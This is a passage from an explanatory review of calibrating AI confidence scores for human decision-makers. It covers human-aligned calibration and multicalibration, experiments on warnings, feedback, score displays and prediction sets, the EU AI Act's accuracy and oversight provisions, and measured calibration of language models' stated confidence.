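A second line of work tries to fit scores to people without making the scores false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked what properties a score needs for a sensible person to make the best possible decisions with it. They considered yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and treated both the AI's score and the person's self-confidence as estimates of the chance of the same event, such as repayment. A program that marks an applicant "will default, 70%" gives a score of 30% for repayment.

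They assume that a rational person follows a monotone rule, meaning that someone who says yes at some combination of AI score and self-confidence would also say yes if either were higher. A loan officer who approves an applicant when both are at 70% should still approve when both are at 80%.

Their Theorem 3 states that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the person's self-confidence rises with the true chance of the event. An invented example with four equally common kinds of applicant shows how this can happen. The table gives the chance of repayment for each kind.

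| AI's score for repayment | Officer doubtful | Officer confident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of applicants with a score of 40% repay, and 60% of those with a score of 60% do. The officer's self-confidence is informative too, since 55% of the applicants they are confident about repay, compared with 45% of the others.

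The best rule is to predict repayment whenever it is more likely than default. Under this rule, a confident officer predicts repayment at a score of 40% and default at 60%, and a doubtful officer does the reverse. Averaged over the four kinds of applicant, the rule is right (70% + 60% + 90% + 80%) / 4 = 75% of the time.

However, a confident officer who follows this rule must change a yes to a no when the AI's score goes up. Among rules that never do this, the best is to predict repayment unless the score is 40% and the officer is doubtful. It is right (70% + 40% + 90% + 80%) / 4 = 70% of the time. That is better than the AI alone (60%) or the officer alone (55%), but five points below the best possible with the same information.

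The loss occurs because calibration is an average. Among applicants with a score of 60%, those the officer feels confident about and those the officer doubts have very different chances of repaying, and the average conceals the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this problem can arise even when the score is the exact probability of the event given everything the AI can observe. The officer may notice things that the AI has no data on, such as how the applicant behaved in an interview, and the score can't reflect how those observations affect the chance of repayment. The proof doesn't establish how common such situations are.

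### Aligning the score with self-confidence

A property called human alignment rules out this problem. A score is perfectly aligned with a person's self-confidence if a rise in either never comes with a lower chance of the event. The loan example violates this condition twice. When the officer is confident, the chance of repayment falls from 70% to 40% as the AI's score rises. When the score is 60%, the chance falls from 80% to 40% as the officer becomes confident. The larger fall, 40 percentage points, is the maximum alignment error.

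Theorem 5 says that with a perfectly aligned score, some monotone rule is as good as the best possible rule. It also limits the loss when alignment is imperfect. If no violation exceeds α, apart from a small share of cases, then some monotone rule comes within

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best expected result. Here u(t, y) is the value of decision t when the outcome is y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If every right decision is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, the expression in brackets is 2.5. An α of 0.02 then guarantees a rule that is right within five percentage points as often as the best one. With the loan example's 40-point error the guarantee is empty, because the limit is 100 points, although the actual loss is only five. The theorem is therefore informative only for scores that are already close to aligned. It also doesn't say whether people will find the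 good rule.

Alignment depends on the order of the scores, not their absolute level, so even overconfident scores can be perfectly aligned. The usual corrections, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, keep that order in a yes-or-no problem, so misaligned scores stay misaligned after correction.

Multicalibration can solve this problem. It requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases, not just overall. Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues introduced it in 2018 to make predictions fair to different groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define the groups by the person's self-confidence. The person first reports how confident they are. The system then looks up how often the event happened in past cases with that level of self-confidence and a similar AI score, and displays that frequency.

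In the loan example, an applicant with an original score of 60% would get a displayed score of 80% if the officer is doubtful and 40% if the officer is confident. An officer who predicts repayment whenever the displayed score is above 50% would then be right 75% of the time.

This secures alignment. If the score is calibrated at every level of self-confidence, a score of b means a chance of b at every level, so a higher score always means a higher chance. If the calibration is off by up to α/2 in either direction, the chance at a lower score can exceed the chance at a higher one by at most α (Theorem 8).

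The method has drawbacks. It needs enough past cases for every combination of score and self-confidence. With four levels of self-confidence and five bands of scores, there are 20 combinations, and estimating each frequency to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 cases per combination, or 8,000 in total. Temperature scaling needs far fewer, because it estimates a single number. People must also report their self-confidence before they see a score, and they may do so carelessly. And because people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's confidence, as Li and colleagues found, a score that fits people at first may fit them less well after they have worked with the system.

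Perfect multicalibration also changes the person's role. The displayed score already includes their self-confidence, which therefore adds nothing further, and the best they can do is act on the score. The officer in the example contributes knowledge, but the system sets how much weight it gets.

### Evidence on alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for alignment in existing data from 471 people in the United States on the same four tasks. The experimenters had told participants that the AI was 80% accurate. The AI was almost perfectly aligned with people on the city task, with more violations on paintings and sarcasm and the most on income. On the city task, people with AI advice also discriminated between the two possible outcomes better than the AI did alone. On the other three, the advice improved people's judgement, but not beyond the AI's. At every level of initial self-confidence,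 people's confidence in the outcome rose with the AI's score, as the assumption of monotone rules predicts.

That is only four tasks, and they differ in many ways besides alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that only an experiment could show whether better alignment improves decisions on the same task.

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence score for red and could revise both answers. Players won a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost a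 point for a wrong one.

The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Each score belonged to two piles, one with slightly more red cards than the score implied and one with slightly fewer. To change the alignment, the experimenters changed which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see fewer red cards from the pile that had more of them, and more from the pile that had fewer. At any given AI score, a player who felt surer of red was therefore less likely to be right about it. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth saw cards selected as in the least aligned group, but received multicalibrated scores, which came from the games of 302 other participants.

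| Group | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards biased against alignment | 0.20 | 3.6% |
| Same bias, multicalibrated scores | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Cards biased in favour of alignment | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 5.5% |

The main measure was how often players' final guesses matched the better colour, meaning the one with more cards in the pile. When players first guessed the worse colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour more often than those in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. These two groups had higher calibration errors, so better calibration can't explain their advantage.

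But that comparison doesn't show what a designer could gain by changing the score, because all three groups had the same AI. The groups differed in the cards they saw, which were systematically misleading for the least aligned group. The score was changed only for the multicalibrated group. The improvement there was about two percentage points, whether players had started with the better or the worse colour, though the evidence for it was strong for the better colour and weak for the worse. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that finer score bands or more calibration data would increase the effect.

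The experiment also gives only limited support to the theorems' explanation that misalignment hurts because it lowers the best result a monotone rule can achieve. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that best result for each group, it barely differed between groups, while the results players actually achieved differed more. Most of the loss in the least aligned group must therefore have come from players doing worse than they could have with a good rule that was available to them.

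### Learning to use an aligned score

One possible reason is that good rules are harder to learn when the score is poorly aligned. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analysed this mathematically, measuring learning by regret, the total value a decision-maker loses over a series of decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

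Without alignment, a learner has to find out separately what to do for every combination of self-confidence and AI score. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, whatever method the learner uses, regret in some situations grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of levels of self-confidence, B the number of different AI scores and T the number of decisions.

With perfect alignment, the best rule is much simpler. Each level of self-confidence has one threshold, and the right decision is yes whenever the AI's score exceeds it. The learner can keep a record for each level of self-confidence, work out which threshold would have given the best results so far, and use it for the next decision. This method's regret grows no faster than √(H × T × log T). This bound doesn't depend on the number of different scores, so learning to use scores shown to the nearest percent is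 no harder than learning to use scores shown in steps of ten.

In the loan example, by contrast, an officer would have to learn that a higher score is a good sign when they are doubtful and a bad sign when they are confident. In the experiment on learning from experience, many people found it too hard to learn even a simple reversal that was the same for every case.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their method by replaying data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except on the income task, it had lower regret than a method that learned each combination separately. None of the scores was perfectly aligned, but the method only needs a higher score to mean a higher chance of the event at each level of self-confidence. This was roughly true everywhere except on the income task.

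The learners in these tests were algorithms, so it is still unknown whether people learn faster from aligned scores. The proof also assumes that decision-makers always find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A trader can follow the price of a share they did not buy, but a bank that turns down a loan applicant cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Fitting the person to the score

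Designers could also try to change people's self-confidence instead of the AI's score. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that doing so could improve the joint performance of people and AI by up to about 50%. That estimate comes from scenarios that assume the intervention succeeds. Simple models in the same study predicted people's self-confidence with 67% accuracy, so a designer relying on them would push someone's self-confidence in the wrong direction in many cases.

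*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint, reports an experiment that changed people's self-confidence using only AI scores. In it, 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first gave probabilities for 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback.

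The AI was right about 94% of the time. A third of the participants saw the AI's uncorrected scores, which were underconfident because developers had trained the network to reproduce people's probability judgements. Another third saw the AI's corrected scores, and the rest saw no scores, only its answer of "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the actual frequencies, so zero is perfect. In the group that had seen uncorrected scores, the error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, or from a typical gap of about 25 percentage points to about 20. It did not improve in the other two groups. Accuracy rose from about 70% by three or four points in every group, with no evidence of a difference between the groups.

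The novices started out overconfident. Nearly half of their first judgements were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. According to the researchers' model, when novices gave a probability of 90%, the cell was a blast only about 65% of the time. After they saw the uncorrected scores, they gave fewer extreme judgements, and that figure rose to about 77%. The corrected scores were in the same extreme ranges for more than 80% of the images, so they gave novices no example of more moderate confidence.

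People seem to have adopted the AI's general level of confidence without learning which cells were difficult. If they had learned this, their judgements should have separated blasts from non-blasts better than those of the group that saw no scores, but the preprint reports no clear advantage. The uncorrected scores helped because their error happened to suit these novices. An overconfident AI might have made the same people worse, and an underconfident one could harm people who already doubt themselves too much.

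This experiment studied teaching, not reliance. Participants saw the AI's predictions only after making their own judgements, which they could not revise, and they received no advice in the final test. Better-calibrated self-confidence might help people decide when to follow an AI later, but the experiment did not test that, and it took place in a single session.

A display that works well for teaching could even harm decisions. A novice who is right 70% of the time should nearly always follow an AI that is right 94% of the time, and underconfident scores would discourage that. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* contrasts its result with the benefit that Vodrahalli and colleagues found from making scores more extreme. A hospital that uses one system both to train staff and to assist them might therefore want lower scores for training and higher ones for assistance. The preprint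 rejects covert misreporting for either purpose. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and accurately disclosed, and stating the purpose of any altered score.

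## Can warnings, feedback or a different display make up for a poor score?

A hospital that buys an AI system often can't correct its scores because it has no access to the model. It can still warn staff that the scores tend to be too high, let them practise on cases with known answers, or ask the supplier for a different display. Experiments have tested each of these remedies, but seldom with scores known to be poor.

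### A warning that people understood

In Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment, a ten-point error in the scores reduced the benefit of advice. They then ran a second experiment with another 126 people, again assigning 42 to an underconfident AI, 42 to a calibrated one and 42 to an overconfident one. This time, participants first read a statement saying which kind of AI they had. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. They then practised on ten photos, learning after each one whether their final answer was right and, at the end, how often they and the AI had been right. After that, they judged 30 photos without feedback, as in the first experiment.

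Most people understood the warning. In the second experiment, 76% of the underconfident group and 74% of the overconfident group correctly described their AI, compared with fewer than a third in the first. In the table, the number before each arrow is from the first experiment and the number after it is from the second.

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
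| Trust in predictions (1 to 7) | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 5.0 | 5.2 → 4.4 |
| Adoption | 40.5% → 44.9% | 57.0% → 58.8% | 69.6% → 46.1% |
| Misuse | 29.6% → 32.1% | 28.2% → 29.1% | 41.3% → 31.6% |
| Disuse | 83.3% → 80.3% | 73.0% → 72.7% | 73.2% → 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 → 7.0 | 11.9 → 12.5 | 7.2 → 8.0 |

Misuse fell in the overconfident group, but disuse rose. If people changed their answers only to agree with the AI, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 1.7 photos, down from 3.5. But they switched to the AI's right answer on only 4.1 photos, down from 5.6. These changes nearly cancel out, so the gain in accuracy rose by less than a point, which could easily be due to chance.

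People warned that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who had received no warning. This is harder to explain, because the warning meant that the AI was more accurate than its scores indicated. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by the social rules they apply to each other, and so see overconfidence as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill. In the second experiment, people who distrusted the scores also tended to distrust the predictions (a correlation of 0.65).

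After the opposite warnings, the two miscalibrated groups behaved almost identically, even though one saw scores averaging 60% and the other 80%. Both adopted the AI's answer about 13 points less often than the calibrated group, whereas they would have matched it if they had simply corrected the scores in their heads. The warnings seem to have removed most of the effect of the ten-point error but made people distrust the AI in general.

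Li and colleagues assessed the warning by comparing two separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to receive it. But the calibrated groups had nearly the same results in both experiments, which suggests that the two samples were similar.

### What a warning leaves out

People who have read that an AI is overconfident know that its scores are probably too high, but not by how much. If they see "Chicago, 85%", the true chance that the answer is right could be 80%, 75% or 55%. Someone who is right 65% of the time should follow the AI if the true chance is 75%, but keep their own answer if it is 55%. The error may also be larger at some scores than at others.

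The example in the warning may have made things worse by leading people to correct the scores by the wrong amount, but that can't be the whole explanation. The overconfident group's example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would get 60%, less than their own accuracy, and would reject advice that was right 70% of the time. The underconfident group's example also had a 20-point gap. Adding 20 points to their average score of 60% should have made them follow the AI more than the calibrated group did, but they followed it less.

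Participants had seen the AI's scores and learned that it was right on seven of the ten practice photos, so they could have estimated the gap themselves. But, as in the first experiment, ten photos were far too few to measure a ten-point gap.

A more useful warning would give the observed accuracy, for example "answers marked 80% to 90% have been right 72% of the time here". Anyone who can write that warning already has the data needed to correct the score.

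### Why feedback worked in one experiment and not in the other

In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people did learn from feedback alone to discount overconfident scores. Neither experiment tested why the results differ, so the following reasons are inferences from their designs.

The most obvious difference is the amount of feedback. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 outcomes, while Li and colleagues gave them ten. People with the overconfident dot-counting AI did little better than guessing over their first ten trials, so an experiment that stopped there would have found little sign of learning.

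Each piece of feedback was also more informative in the dot experiment, where people judged whether the AI was right and then learned whether it was. In the practice round with city photos, people instead learned whether their own final answer was right. If someone rejected the AI's answer of "Chicago" and wrongly answered "New York", they still did not know whether the AI had been right, because the photo might show San Francisco.

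In the dot experiment, people had no evidence of their own, so they could only study the score. In the photo experiment, they had their own answer to defend and had to learn when the AI judged better than they did, which is harder than learning when it is right. The scores in the dot experiment also separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones unusually well, and those in the photo experiment may not have.

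Finally, Li and colleagues combined feedback with a warning. Li and Steyvers's model suggests that people with the overconfident AI came to trust it less and learned, mainly from its right answers, to pay more attention to differences between its scores. By the last ten trials, they accepted 92% of the AI's right answers, so their scepticism had not stopped them from relying on it when it was right. A warning could lower people's general trust without teaching them to use the differences between scores, and feedback might have worked better without the warning. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the warning and the amount of feedback separately on the same task.

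### Correcting people's self-confidence

Another remedy is to correct people's confidence in their own answers, which they compare with the AI's score. Ma and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to name facts that counted against each of their answers and say why they might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group practised on 20 extra profiles, learning after each whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. This group also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

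People's self-confidence became better calibrated when they argued against their own answers or practised with feedback, but not when they made bets. They found arguing against themselves more mentally demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose practice with feedback for their next experiment, in which 117 people worked with a calibrated AI that was right on 75% of profiles.

People who had practised with feedback more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Their final answers were more accurate and they underrelied on the AI less, but their overreliance did not change.

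Some of the improvement probably came from practice at the task. Before seeing advice, the feedback group answered correctly 78% of the time, more often than the AI or the other group. When the AI was right, Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as underreliance, so better first answers would reduce measured underreliance even if people used the advice in the same way. When people and the AI initially disagreed, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

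Correcting people's self-confidence could even backfire when the AI's score is poor. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, people with corrected self-confidence made more errors than the others. Even a calibrated AI produces such cases, but an overconfident one is confidently wrong more often. Suppose an AI marks an answer 80% when the true chance is 60%. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and knows it, will follow the AI and do worse than an equally skilled person who believes they are right 85% of the time. The second person will keep their own answer because their overconfidence offsets the AI's. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before trying to correct people's self-confidence.

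### Percentages, words and frequencies

A designer can also show the score in another form. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, randomly assigned 50 people without medical training to four displays: no score, an uncorrected percentage, a corrected percentage, or a corrected score shown as a frequency. Participants judged whether each of 15 photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. They received no feedback. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs (80%). Its uncorrected scores averaged 88% and its corrected scores 80%.

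The frequency display might show that, out of 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. With this display, people who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its prediction when its confidence was higher. Among people who saw either percentage or no score, switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence.

Yet no display detectably reduced overreliance. When people had the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with the uncorrected percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. With about 20 cases per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment is one of the few to compare uncorrected scores, corrected scores and no scores with one another, but with about a dozen people per group, it is too small to show that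 correction makes no difference.

The frequency display also changed the numbers themselves. Cao and colleagues obtained the 51 by taking 72% of 72, but a classifier that always names the likelier class would call all 100 cases with this score benign and get 72 of them right. The extra multiplication widens the gaps between scores, turning 60% into 36 and 95% into 90. People may have responded to these wider gaps rather than to the frequency format.

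The task also limits what any display can achieve. People first answered "cancer" in 59% of cases, although they had read that only about 20% of lesions were cancerous. Someone who fears missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm can sensibly reject "benign, 72%", even though this counts in the experiment as failing to follow good advice.

An AI system can express its confidence in words instead of numbers. Fregosi and colleagues used verbal labels in their puzzle experiment and Li and colleagues used percentages, but neither compared the two. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) made a direct comparison for climate reports in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. They found that people read phrases such as "very likely" as closer to even odds than the United Nations' climate panel intends, and that showing the numbers beside the words brought readings closer to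 the intended meaning. Words might therefore tone down an overconfident AI's scores, but they would also weaken high scores that are justified. A label based on an uncorrected score will also carry over any error in that score.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists several possible answers instead of giving one answer with a percentage. The usual method is conformal prediction, which adjusts the number of answers listed so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

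The developer takes n calibration cases with known answers and computes s = 1 − p for each, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. A large s means that the model thought the truth unlikely. For an allowed error rate α, the developer sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If this number is q, the set for a new case contains every class that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

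With 99 past skin lesions and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest value of s is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. The lesion from the earlier example, which the network scored as 84% harmless mole, 11% melanoma and 4% wart, would appear as "harmless mole or melanoma". A doctor who saw only "harmless mole, 84%" might not think of melanoma.

This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the method uses them only to decide which classes to include and takes the cut-off from actual results. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. But the rate can be lower for some kinds of case. If 80 of 100 cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the 20 hard cases need to contain it only 70% of the time to give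 90% overall.

Experiments on how well people use these sets have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared conformal sets with displays of the AI's top answer or top few answers. On easy images, the conformal sets were no better than these simpler displays and sometimes worse. On images unlike the training data, the conformal sets had some advantage, especially when they were small.

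### Matching the display to the task

The best display may depend on the type of problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students two kinds of difficult problem with different forms of AI support, 20 students to each. The AI was right on six of every ten problems, and its probabilities were uncorrected.

Students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer, depending on the form of support. Those who also saw the AI's probabilities did best, but the differences between the forms of support could be due to chance. Students who saw the AI's written explanations corrected 16% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but this difference fell just short of statistical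 significance.

The results were very different on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

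Only the students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. Seeing its probabilities helped no more than seeing only its answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that the AI used for the logic questions often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, while the network used for the puzzles tended to spread them over several options. The explanations for the logic questions were also in words, like the questions, so students could check them against the text. But the task, the model, the explanations and the scores all changed at once, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

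Explanations can also persuade people without helping them. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate.

Another option is to hide the AI's advice when its score is low. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often the final answers to the visual puzzles would have been right if the AI's answer had been used whenever its highest probability exceeded the next by more than ten percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. The result was 69.5%, nine percentage points better than the students who saw the probabilities. However, those students had seen the AI's advice before giving the answers used in this calculation. If a system hid the advice, their accuracy might be closer to the 24.6% that students managed alone.

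Withholding advice is more promising when people have useful knowledge of their own. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) used wildlife conservation data to test a system that hands uncertain cases to people. People judged these cases more accurately when they knew the system had deferred to them but not what it had predicted.

### Displays that need calibration data

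Most of these remedies need past cases with known answers, which are also what a developer needs to correct the score.

| Remedy | Use of past cases with known answers |
|---|---|
| Warning that scores run high or low | Needed to establish the direction of the error |
| Past record or frequency at each score | Needed at every level of score |
| Prediction sets | Needed to choose the cut-off |
| Practice with feedback | Needed as practice material |
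| Arguing against one's own answer | Not needed |
| Words instead of percentages | Needed only if the words are to match real frequencies |
| No advice below a set score | Needed only to know how often the advice still shown is right |

A developer who has these cases and can change the software has little reason to show an uncorrected score with a warning. Temperature scaling usually needs fewer cases than a reliable record of accuracy at each score. The developer can also show the corrected score beside a prediction set or an explanation, since these give the reader different information. If a hospital can't change a supplier's software, the best it can offer its staff may be a table of how often answers at each score have been right at that hospital.

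### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Three of its articles are relevant to confidence scores.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy deployers can expect, including the metrics, and where applicable must give information that helps them interpret the output. Article 15 repeats the requirement to state accuracy levels and metrics, and also requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

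Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

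None of the three articles mentions confidence scores or calibration. A provider could declare an accuracy of 90% for a system that gives every answer a confidence score of 99%, and it is unclear from the articles whether such output would count as interpretable. A loan officer also can't learn from an accuracy figure how often applicants marked "will repay, 71%" repay. Stating the accuracy may also encourage overreliance. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which stating any accuracy made people rely on the AI more, even when the figure was 50% on a choice between two answers.

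Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance. Its emphasis on awareness also rests on the assumption that people who know about a weakness will act on it sensibly. In the second city-photo experiment, most people knew about the overconfidence. They accepted less of the bad advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice, which offset the gain.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

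## Confidence stated by language models

Most of the experiments described so far put a score beside an answer from a short list, such as "benign" or "will repay". A language model instead generates free text, which can include a statement of confidence. People therefore judge the answer by its wording and length as well as by any percentage.

### Four scores for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model where Australia's parliament sat in 1920. The right answer is Melbourne, since parliament did not move to Canberra until 1927. The figures below are invented.

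A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a softmax gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a model might give "Melbourne" 40%, "In Melbourne" 20%, "Parliament House, Melbourne" 10%, "Canberra" 25% and all other answers combined 5%. If the model answers "Melbourne", the token probability of that answer is 40%.

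In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to the token "true" (for example, 75%) as the confidence score.

Another way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model how sure it is, which might produce "95%" or "I'm quite sure". This works even when the developer gives no access to token probabilities, but the answer is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people who express it are right.

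The last source is agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers the question 20 times, with some randomness each time, and 14 of the answers name Melbourne, the score is 70%. The extra answers take more computing time, and someone has to decide which of them mean the same thing.

A developer could therefore show the same answer with a score of 40%, 70%, 75% or 95%, and all four would be uncorrected.

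### Why a likely wording isn't a likely truth

The 40% is low because the model divides its probability among several ways of writing "Melbourne". Length also lowers the probability. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 36%, even if every statement in it is true. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this probability of generating a text from the probability that the text is correct, which is what users want to know.

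Counting repeated answers by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from being treated as different answers, but a model can still repeat a wrong answer consistently. If most of the text a model learned from wrongly placed Australia's 1920 parliament in Canberra, the model might answer "Canberra" 20 times out of 20.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which distorts the letter's token probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

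This may explain why studies disagree about which score is better calibrated. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was calibrated about as well as token probabilities, or slightly better, in GPT-4o and two Llama models that reasoned first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in a set of language models that included Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Gemma answered 16% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error (ECE) was 50% for token probabilities and 78% for stated confidence.

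A model may also contain information about its accuracy that doesn't affect the percentage it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in models' internal activity that tracked accuracy well and another, almost unrelated to the first, that tracked stated confidence. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first made stated confidence much better calibrated.

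### How well current models are calibrated

Studies of earlier language models mostly found that the models' stated confidence was too high. Recent results depend heavily on the model and on how hard the questions are.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school test, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

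To vary the difficulty without changing the task, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the stated chance averaged 34%, while the real chance was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, the stated chance averaged 81%, while the real chance was 92%.

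Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on this task. Their average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary chat models. This result may overstate how well calibrated they are, though, because some models' training data may have included the life tables.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them from early 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, on which lower is better and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was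 also one of the newest. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences don't come from calibration alone.

The two leading models did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error from its stated confidence, giving extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. According to the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46%. Gemini would have had about the same error if it had stated 96% confidence in every answer. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these poor results, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could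 be wrong.

The same language model can be underconfident on one set of questions and far too confident on another, so a single calibration figure is a poor guide to how far to trust it on a particular task.

### What post-training does to calibration

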